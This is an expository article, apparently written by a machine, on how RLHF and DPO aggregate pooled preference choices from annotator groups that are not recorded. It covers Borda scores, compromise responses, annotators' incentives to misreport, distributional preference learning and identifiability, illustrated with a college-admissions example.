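# Aggregating preferences from groups when group membership is unobserved in alignment data

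## Preference data and what they leave unrecorded

Developers train chatbots partly on human choices. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of response people picked. The choices come from many people, who often want different things. Aggregating preferences when group membership is unobserved means training a model on these pooled choices without a record of which group each person belongs to.

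*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose assistant helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful, and some of the comparisons involve the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else. Training follows the majority, so the assistant mentions the grant less. The well-off students gain slightly, but the low-income students lose a great deal because they relied on the assistant to learn how they could pay for college. The company never recorded income, so it can see how many customers preferred each response but not that the minority votes came from low-income students.

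### From choices to a trained model

An annotator is a person whose choices between responses serve as training data. The annotator sees a prompt and two or more responses, usually written by models, and says which is best. Some interfaces allow finer answers. *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's course on training from human feedback shows an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude and a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Lambert notes that in practice almost everyone reduces these answers to one chosen and one rejected response. This discards how much the annotator cared, which is what separates the two kinds of student in the admissions example.

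The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that a reward function $r(x, y)$ scores each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and that the probability of choosing response $a$ over response $b$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding ten points to every reward changes no prediction, so we can learn only differences in reward from choices. Suppose 80% of the admissions company's customers are well off, and 80% of all votes go to essay advice over a response about the grant. The fitted reward for essay advice is then higher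 by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula in two stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains them for readers with a background in statistics. In the first stage, the developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The resulting reward model can score responses that no annotator saw.

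The second stage changes the chatbot itself. Its policy $\pi$ is the probability distribution over responses that it produces for a given prompt. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward of those responses, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

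KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each response the new policy writes, its probability under the new policy is divided by its probability under the old one. The divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy trained only on its score can exploit its errors.

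The objective's exact solution multiplies each response's old probability by $\exp(r/\tau)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the admissions assistant used to give essay advice and grant information equally often, a reward gap of 1.39 moves it to essay advice 80% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 94% of the time at $\tau = 0.5$. A weak penalty can therefore turn a four-fifths majority among annotators into near-unanimity in the output.

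Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same objective without a reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Nobody could compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels from the difference that Bradley-Terry needs. The developer can therefore put the log-ratios straight into the choice formula and fit the policy to the recorded choices. That saves a good deal of machinery and keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

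Liu and colleagues point out that the assumption includes the claim that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Under this claim, the 80-to-20 tally means that every student leans towards essay advice and picks it four times in five. One common extension multiplies the reward gap by a reliability parameter for each annotator, so that careful people follow the reward closely and careless ones choose nearly at random. This allows for differences in care or expertise, but it still gives everyone the same ranking of responses, so it doesn't help the students who need the grant.

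### Groups and demographic categories

A group is a set of annotators who share a reward function. Some papers call this a "type". Demographic categories such as income or nationality matter only to the extent that they track what people want from the model. For example, a low-income student who has already applied for the Pell Grant may want essay advice, as the majority does, and would then belong to the majority group.

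Survey evidence suggests that the difference between group and category is large in practice. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had picked to differ in values (for instance, one secular, one traditional and one balanced). The researchers scored each person on two dimensions, secular against traditional values and self-expression against survival (roughly, personal autonomy against economic and physical security). In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four quadrants formed by these dimensions, so labeling people by country would leave much of the disagreement within each category.

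The scores in the same survey formed a single peak around the balanced middle, with no separate clusters. A finite list of groups, each with its own reward function, is therefore only an approximation of people like these, though it may be a useful one.

Disagreement can also have sources other than group membership. HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, combines comparisons in which annotators judged helpfulness with comparisons in which they judged harmlessness. A developer who pools the two parts loses track of which objective lay behind each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. Someone who looks for groups of annotators in the pooled data might mistake the effect of the two sets of instructions for a difference between two groups of people.

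### Levels of record

How much anyone can learn about groups depends on what the developer stored with each choice. The least informative record is the anonymous comparison, which contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, but no link to the annotator's other choices. From anonymous comparisons, the admissions company can compute win rates, the share of the population that chooses one response over another. An 80% win rate could equally come from a population in which one student in five always wants the grant information, or from one in which every student chooses the winning response 80% of the time. The company often cannot distinguish such cases using anonymous choices alone.

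Linked comparisons also record which choices came from the same annotator, typically through a pseudonymous ID. The company might then notice that students who pick grant information also tend to pick responses about tuition costs over responses about campus life. Such patterns are evidence of a group, even though nobody knows yet what its members have in common.

Repeated questions are linked comparisons in which the same annotator judges the same pair twice. They measure how much of the disagreement comes from individual annotators changing their answers. If every student picks essay advice with probability 0.8, independently each time, a student gives the same answer twice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If the population instead consists of two groups with firm opinions, every student gives the same answer both times.

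Real annotators often change their judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that draw on stored facts about their users, ten participants judged the same response pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called one response much better, but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it is plausible that stronger preferences are more stable.

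*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) supports this with a looser test on existing data. In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated responses from many models, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they rated. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the proportion was about a third. Some of those gaps may be justified, since the prompts were similar but not identical. Even so, anyone who treats each recorded choice as a fixed preference will infer more groups than there are.

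A group label is a recorded fact that assigns an annotator to a group, such as family income or the answer to a survey question about what the person wants from a chatbot. A company could store labels without linking votes by the same annotator, for example by recording "low income" beside each vote and keeping no user ID. Labels cost money to collect and may expose private circumstances, and their value depends on how well the recorded fact predicts the annotator's reward function.

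### What public datasets record

Lambert observes that very few open models come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind them, so any survey of what developers record relies on a handful of public releases, which differ widely. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) note in *The PRISM Alignment Project* that Anthropic's researchers did not release annotator IDs with HH-RLHF. The PRISM dataset links every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a survey profile. Zhang and colleagues built a larger dataset than PRISM, Community Alignment, with more choices per person. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two unnamed models and vote. LMSYS, which first ran the site, published votes on 33,000 conversations from 2023 with an anonymised user ID. For a later release of 140,000 conversations, the main fields that LMArena (2025) lists include a session ID but no user ID.

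| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Links between one person's choices | Facts about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | None released | None released |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 33,000 | Over 13,000 | User ID | None listed |
| Chatbot Arena, 2025 | 140,000 | Not stated | Within a session only | None listed |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Annotator ID | Demographics, stated preferences |
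| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | Annotator ID | Country, age, gender, ethnicity |

Linking choices to the person who made them helps little if each person made only a couple. The 2023 Arena release averages about two and a half conversations per user. In the 2025 data, around 70% of votes are the first in their session, so there are roughly 1.4 votes per session. PRISM has a median of 19 comparisons per annotator, and Community Alignment has a median of 67. HH-RLHF has far more, with 115 people making nearly 170,000 choices, an average of almost 1,500 each. But without IDs, those choices can't be linked to the people who made them.

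The last column of the table contains mostly demographic facts, which are group labels only insofar as demographics predict what people want. PRISM comes closest to the stricter sense of a group label, because its participants also stated which behaviours they wanted from a model before rating any responses.

It also matters whether different people judged the same items. Arena visitors write their own prompts, and according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, prompts in the 2025 data almost never recur across pairs of models. PRISM likewise has one annotator per prompt. In both datasets, an analyst can compare two people only through their reactions to different questions. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 lists individual preferences from up to three annotators for each of its 40,476 samples. MultiPref has four preferences per item,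 two from experts and two from crowdworkers, drawn from a pool of 227 people. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on MultiPref but kept only one of the four preferences at random, to imitate how developers normally collect such data.

Even detailed records can't show how people would have judged responses they were never offered. If the admissions assistant never writes a response about the Pell Grant, no student can choose one, and the low-income students' preference for it goes unrecorded. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in 21 current models. Across sets of four responses to everyday prompts, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no response expressing traditional values, or none expressing survival values. Asking a single model to write four responses with diverse values raised the average share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. Developers who want to learn about groups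 therefore have to vary the responses as well as record information about the people choosing between them.

### Rankings, Borda scores and Condorcet winners

When people disagree, some rule has to turn their preferences into one decision. Social choice theory studies such rules, and Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, applies it to preference learning. For example, five students might rank three responses to a student who asks how to prepare for college. Response A gives essay advice, B gives an overview of costs and financial aid, and C covers only the Pell Grant. Three well-off students rank them A, B, C, and two low-income students rank them B, C, A. A complete list of everyone's rankings, such as this one, is called a profile. A voting rule takes any profile and returns a winner. Plurality, the most familiar rule, counts first places and picks A by three votes to two.

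A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. Here it is again A, which beats both B and C by three to two.

The Borda score counts how many alternatives each voter places below a response. A gets two points from each of the three well-off students and none from the others, for a total of six. B gets one point from each well-off student and two from each of the two low-income students, for a total of seven. C gets two points in all. B therefore has the highest Borda score, although a majority prefers A to B. Two students rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. The Borda score can also be expressed as a response's average win rate against the alternatives. B wins 40% of votes against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, while A averages 60%. The result depends on which alternatives are included. Without C, which no student ranks first,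 A would have a higher Borda score than B.

The Borda score and the Condorcet winner depend only on win rates, so both can be found from anonymous comparisons. The Borda score matters most for what follows, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard reward-model training on pooled choices ranks responses by it. It always gives an answer, though possibly a tie, whereas a Condorcet winner may not exist. If three students rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each response loses to one other, so there is no Condorcet winner, and all three tie with a Borda score of three.

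## What one reward model learns from pooled groups

### The Borda theorem

A reward model trained on anonymous comparisons gives each response to a prompt a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what that score measures when annotators want different things. They write an annotator's reward as $r(a,z)$, where $a$ is a response and $z$ is the hidden context, which the reward model never sees. In the admissions example, $z$ is the student's income. It could also be the month in which someone answered or a lapse of attention. Suppose each annotator picks whichever response has the higher reward for them. The pooled data then contain only win rates, which average over all values of $z$:

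$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[\,r(a,z) > r(b,z)\,\big].$$

The developer fits a reward $\hat r(a)$ that doesn't depend on $z$. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores.

To see why, consider one response's score during training. Raising the score raises the win rates that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for that response. If those predictions are too low on average, a higher score makes the recorded choices more probable. If they are too high, a lower score does. Training settles only when the average predicted win rate of every response equals its average actual win rate:

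$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(c)\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} p(a,c).$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses, and a response counts as winning half the time against itself. The right-hand side ranks responses by Borda score. The left-hand side depends on $a$ only through $\hat r(a)$ and increases with it, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted reward.

Of the five students in the previous section, the three well-off students rank essay advice (A), the overview of costs and aid (B) and the Pell Grant response (C) in that order, and the two low-income students rank them B, C, A. The best-fitting rewards for the pooled rankings are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

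| Pair | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 40% | 58% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is off by about 18 percentage points, and the model predicts the wrong winner between A and B. But the errors cancel in each response's average, which is 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, exactly as in the votes.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Those early authors assumed that a single Bradley-Terry model had produced the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to chatbot training, where that assumption fails.

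DPO, which skips the reward model, also follows Borda scores. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the higher a response's Borda score, the more DPO multiplies its probability under the reference policy. In RLHF, as the developer reduces the KL penalty toward zero, the policy moves all its probability to the response with the highest Borda score (*Distortion of AI Alignment*, 2025). For the five students, the assistant would always give the overview.

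The theorem assumes that training can set each response's score freely. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses it to show that if annotators agree on a pair whatever their hidden context, the pooled reward ranks the pair correctly. But a real reward model shares its parameters across all responses, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and coauthors that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a pair backwards even when every annotator agrees on it, if other comparisons have more influence on the weights.

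Developers can also change the rule before training starts. When several people judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's choice and treat the dissent as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majority votes they win. Among the five students, A wins both of its head-to-head votes, so dropping the dissent changes the winner from B to A.

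### Borda scores and average rewards

The company might instead want the response with the highest average reward across students. It could ask for numerical ratings and fit a score to them by least-squares regression, which minimises the average squared difference between the score and the ratings. The mean of a set of ratings minimises this difference, so, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, regression learns the average reward even without data on the hidden context.

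Suppose the well-off 80% of customers rate essay advice 6 out of 10 and grant information 5, while the low-income 20% rate them 3 and 10. Essay advice averages 5.4 and grant information averages 6, so a reward model fitted to the ratings by regression favours grant information. If customers instead choose between the two, essay advice wins 80% of the votes, and a reward model trained on those votes favours it.

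A choice records the direction of a preference but not its size. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile across annotators, where the percentile is the share of responses an annotator likes less, counting ties as half. A student who needs a grant to afford college can move a response about it from the bottom of their list to the top, but no further. This limit protects a population from people with extreme tastes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. But the limit also hides how much the student needs the grant.

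When annotators choose with Bradley-Terry noise, their choices reveal some information about preference intensity, because a larger reward gap makes the choice more consistent. The effect soon levels off. A gap of 4 already produces the same choice 98% of the time, so a gap of 40 can add at most two percentage points.

Borda scores and average rewards can disagree even when a majority prefers the response with the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. For the first, 60% of people assign a value of 10 and the rest assign 0. For the second, 90% assign 3 and the rest assign 1. Everyone assigns 2 to the third. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and 60% of people prefer the first response to each of the others. But the second response beats the third 90% of the time, which raises its average win rate to 65%, compared with 60% for the first. The reward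 model therefore ranks the second response highest.

The two rankings agree if each person's reward for a response equals the average plus a random deviation, drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution for every response. They can disagree when some responses divide people more than others, as grant information does. A developer can't correct for this using anonymous comparisons alone, because those comparisons don't determine the average reward (the next section explains why).

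### Compromise responses

Borda scores favour responses that few people rank near the bottom. Halpern and colleagues describe this as preferring broad acceptability to strong support, and mention the classic criticism that it helps bland options beat distinctive ones. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) objects to Borda with an example about favourite colours, where the votes have the same pattern as the five students' votes. Three of five people rank blue first, but red wins by seven points to six. Whether that is a fault depends on the case. In the admissions example, the overview wins as a compromise, and it at least tells low-income students that aid exists.

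A compromise can also be something hardly anyone wants. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of people who read summaries:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium-length summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score, measured as the share of comparisons they win. People who want long summaries choose medium over short with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, and so do people who slightly prefer medium. People who want short summaries choose medium over short with probability $\sigma(-3) = 0.047$. The average is 0.503. By symmetry, medium does equally well against long, and short and long tie with each other. Medium therefore wins 50.3% of its comparisons, and short and long each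 win 49.8%.

The fitted reward for medium summaries is only 0.013 higher than for the other two lengths. The larger problem is that the pooled reward has lost nearly all the information about what people want. Suppose the reference policy writes each length equally often and the KL penalty has $\tau = 0.1$. Training on the average rewards would cut medium summaries to 2% of the output, but training on the pooled choices would leave them at 36%.

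Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three equal groups whose favourites lay ten steps apart. The policy that maximised average reward concentrated on the favourites of the two outer groups, while DPO's policy concentrated on the middle.

### Dependence on the sampled responses

A response's average reward doesn't depend on the other responses annotators happened to see, but its Borda score does. If some alternatives appear more often than others in the data, they count for more in the average win rate. Shirali and colleagues show how little it can take to change the winner, using two groups of equal size:

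| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward and narrowly beats response 1 in direct comparisons. Group A chooses response 1 over response 2 with probability $\sigma(5) = 0.993$ and group B does so with probability $\sigma(-6) = 0.002$, for an average of 49.8%. But response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5% of comparisons, the average of $\sigma(2)$ and $\sigma(-1)$, whereas response 2 beats response 3 in 52.0%, the average of $\sigma(-3)$ and $\sigma(5)$.

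The outcome therefore depends on how often response 3 appears. Let responses 1 and 2 each make up a share $s$ of the sampled responses, and let response 3 make up a share $q$. The Borda score of response 1 minus that of response 2 is

$$(0.4979 - 0.5021)\,s + (0.5749 - 0.5204)\,q = -0.0042\,s + 0.0545\,q.$$

With $q = 0.02$ and $s = 0.49$, the difference is −0.0010 and response 2 wins. With $q = 0.04$ and $s = 0.48$, it is +0.0002 and response 1 wins. Nobody's preferences have changed, and collecting more data of the same kind would not make response 2 win again. The gaps are so small that a policy trained with a normal KL penalty would barely change, but they grow as response 3 becomes more common. When all three responses appear equally often, response 1 scores 0.524 and response 2 scores 0.507.

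The winner can also depend on how consistent the annotators are. When Shirali and colleagues keep the equal sampling but halve the effect of every reward gap on people's choices, the annotators choose more randomly and Response 2 wins again.

Near-duplicates cause a related problem. Language models often write the same answer in several wordings, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of variants can change the fitted rewards. Suppose the five students also see three paraphrases of the overview, B, and find them exactly as good. B wins half its comparisons with each paraphrase, so its average win rate falls from 70% to 58%. Essay advice beats each paraphrase by three votes to two and stays at 60%, so the paraphrases move it ahead of B. Procaccia and coauthors developed a remedy that gives a response less weight in training if it has many close neighbours, but the developer then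 has to decide how to measure closeness.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often sampling matters for real opinions, using 19 surveys from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They treated the answers to each question as the responses and grouped participants by party leaning. They estimated each group's reward for an answer from the share of the group that chose it, then used these rewards to calculate how any two answers would fare head to head. Starting from equal sampling, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the Borda ranking.

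They found such a change for 306 of 1,519 questions (20%), and for 136 (9%) the top answer could change. The median change was 0.23 in total variation distance, which is the share of samples that has to move from some answers to others. Shirali and colleagues call this modest, but on a question with four answers it could mean cutting one answer from 25% of the samples to 2%. That would be strange in a survey, but less so in chatbot data, where a model may hardly ever write certain kinds of response.

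In one question, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Under equal sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda score, although each political group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting the sampling by 0.2 was enough to change the Borda winner.

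This example is not typical. For most questions, the Borda ranking matched the ranking by average reward, possibly because the groups answered in similar ways. The head-to-head results also came from a model of how people choose, and party leaning is only one way to divide a population. The survey test therefore suggests that pooling is harmless for many questions and matters for a minority, but it can't show how often pooling matters in chatbot data.

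### Incentives to misreport

Under Borda, annotators can help their favourite response by voting against its strongest rival, even in comparisons where they prefer the rival. The three well-off students want essay advice, but the overview beats it by seven points to six. Suppose they vote for the Pell Grant response over the overview whenever they see that pair. The overview falls to four points, the Pell Grant response rises to five, and essay advice wins with six. This strategy has some risk, because the Pell Grant response, which these students like least, is now only one point behind the winner.

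Siththaranjan and colleagues drew this conclusion from their theorem because social choice theorists have long known that Borda rewards this kind of vote. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines a simpler tactic, exaggeration. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a student who slightly prefers essay advice might honestly choose it 60% of the time. By choosing it every time, the student raises its win rate and pulls the policy towards it, even when there are only two responses.

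Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether a different training method could remove annotators' incentive to misreport their preferences. They call a method strategyproof if annotators never gain by answering according to a false reward function, whatever the others do. They showed that two existing methods for diverse annotators are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to no one else.

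With $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can also, in the worst case, produce a policy that delivers at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average reward. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Under the form of the theorem it uses, a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter's preferences or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can produce an outcome contrary to what nearly everyone wants.

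Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates a separate reward function for each annotator and takes the median of each parameter. An extreme claim by one person moves a median very little. Under some assumptions about the prompts and the available policies, the possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons. The method needs to know which comparisons came from the same annotator, so the admissions company couldn't use it on anonymous votes. Some methods that reflect population shares, described in a later section, also limit what a group can gain by lying.

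These results concern incentives and don't show that annotators lie. Paid annotators may not care how the chatbot turns out, and someone who votes strategically needs a rough idea of how others will vote. The danger seems greater where the feedback comes from users who have a stake in the outcome and can coordinate.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a way to detect hidden context without recording it. Distributional preference learning trains the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ is

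$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the chance that a random score from $a$'s distribution exceeds a random score from $b$'s. A second version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement or other hidden context, so it needn't shrink as the data grow.

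A synthetic test shows how anonymous votes can reveal a spread of rewards across annotators. Each response had a quality between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's reward equalled the quality. From 0.8 upwards, the reward was twice the quality for half the annotators and zero for the other half. When two responses are both below 0.8, the one with higher quality wins. A divisive response, at 0.8 or above, wins half its comparisons with every response below 0.8, and a single score can't reproduce that pattern. The distributional model correctly gave the divisive responses a wide spread.

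Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset with explained variance, $r^2$. This is the variance of the mean scores across responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance of scores within a response. A value near 1 means that differences between responses account for almost all the variation in scores, while a low value suggests hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main experiment, from 2023, used HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. In the original data, the prompt often reveals the objective, because prompts in the harmlessness half mostly try to provoke bad behaviour. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons according to the opposite objective. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, a small open model with seven billion parameters.

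Explained variance was lower for mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data than for either alone. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation, it was 0.89 for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. In the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and from harmlessness data alone in the other, a developer would need a comparable dataset without the suspected hidden context to interpret the number.

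The second part of the experiment tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues took 187 pairs of responses to such prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often a reward model preferred the harmful one. They also tried risk-averse scoring, which uses the 1st percentile of a response's score distribution instead of its mean. For a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a response that some annotators would score very low gets a heavy penalty.

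| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, risk-averse | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

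The improvement came from the risk-averse scoring. When the distributional models ranked responses by mean score, they preferred harmful responses more often than the ordinary model did. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with them would behave.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later tried the method on real disagreement between people, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five people judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, with at least some strong preferences, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of the disagreement came from taste or unclear prompts rather than mistakes, and length was the most common cause. Ordinary reward models scored one response above the other by about as much on these pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

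Zhang, Wang and colleagues then measured how well several reward models identify divided pairs. The score is the probability that a model rates a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed pair, so random guessing would give 0.5. Each cell below gives the result for MultiPref first and HelpSteer2 second.

| Reward model | Accuracy on annotators' choices | Identifying divided pairs |
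|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, majority labels | 66% / 68% | 0.458 / 0.482 |
| Mean and deviation, 2023 version | 53% / 57% | 0.549 / 0.573 |
| Mean and deviation, revised | 66% / 68% | 0.615 / 0.582 |

The 2023 version did slightly better than chance at finding disagreement, but it lost more than ten points of accuracy. The revised version learns from ties and from the difference between slight and strong preferences, and it accounts for people tending to give similar scores to similar responses. These changes restored the accuracy, but the model was still weak at identifying disagreement. A categorical model trained on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings reached 0.648, which is too low to rely on for any single pair. On present evidence, distributional methods are more useful for choosing which prompts a person should inspect than for deciding what the chatbot should say.

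Even with a perfect estimate of how much preferences for a response vary, a developer couldn't tell who disagrees, because the estimate isn't linked to the people who hold those preferences. Risk-averse scoring has the same limitation, since it penalises a response in the same way whether a minority finds it dangerous or merely distasteful.

Suppose two responses each score 10 with half the students and 0 with the other half. If the same students like both, neither response helps the other half, and the assistant needs a third option. If a different half likes each response, the assistant could serve everyone equally by alternating between them. The predicted distributions are identical in both cases. To distinguish the cases, the company would need to know how the same student judged both responses.

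## What can be inferred about groups from anonymous choices

The two populations in the last example produce the same win rates, so the admissions company could collect a million more anonymous votes without learning which population it has. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data of that kind would reveal it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, write the definition as a system of equations. Suppose a model with unknown parameters $\theta$ predicts a win rate $P_\theta(a,b)$ for each pair of responses, and an analyst knows every true win rate exactly. If the true parameters are $\theta^*$, the model is identifiable there when the equations

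$$P_\theta(a,b) = P_{\theta^*}(a,b) \quad \text{for every pair } a, b$$

have no solution except $\theta = \theta^*$.

The definition of identifiability leaves out sampling error and computing time. If a quantity isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind or a better training method can't recover it, so the developer has to collect a different kind of data or assume more about how people choose. Even an identifiable quantity may require far more data than anyone could afford to collect.

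### Opposite reward functions

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof that pairwise choices don't identify the groups in a population when each annotator makes only one. They assume that an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its formality or level of detail:

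$$r(x,y) = \beta^\top \psi(x,y).$$

Here $\psi$ lists the features and $\beta$ lists the weights, which differ from person to person. Inferring the groups means recovering the distribution of $\beta$ across the population.

Suppose half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, $-\beta$. If the first half gives one response a lead of $d$ over another, the second half gives it a lead of $-d$. The win rate is

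$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-d) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

because $\sigma(-d) = 1 - \sigma(d)$. This holds for every pair of responses and for any $\beta$. A population in which nobody cares about any of the features also produces 50% on every pair. Anonymous comparisons therefore can't distinguish two strongly opposed groups from general indifference.

Uneven splits cause the same problem. If 60% of people have weights $\beta$ and 40% have $-\beta$, the win rate is $0.6\,\sigma(d) + 0.4\,(1-\sigma(d))$, or $0.4 + 0.2\,\sigma(d)$. If 20% have weights $\beta$ and the other 80% are indifferent, the win rate is $0.2\,\sigma(d) + 0.8 \times 0.5$, which is the same. Under this model, pairwise choices show only how many more people hold each set of weights than hold the opposite set. A developer who saw these votes couldn't tell whether a large minority wanted the reverse of what the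 chatbot was learning to do.

### Choices among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the ambiguity disappears if each annotator picks the best of three responses. Suppose half of the students want formal replies and assign rewards of 1, 0 and −1 to a formal, a neutral and a casual response, while the other half want casual replies and assign −1, 0 and 1. In the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several options, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward.

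| Students | Formal | Neutral | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want formal replies | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Want casual replies | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
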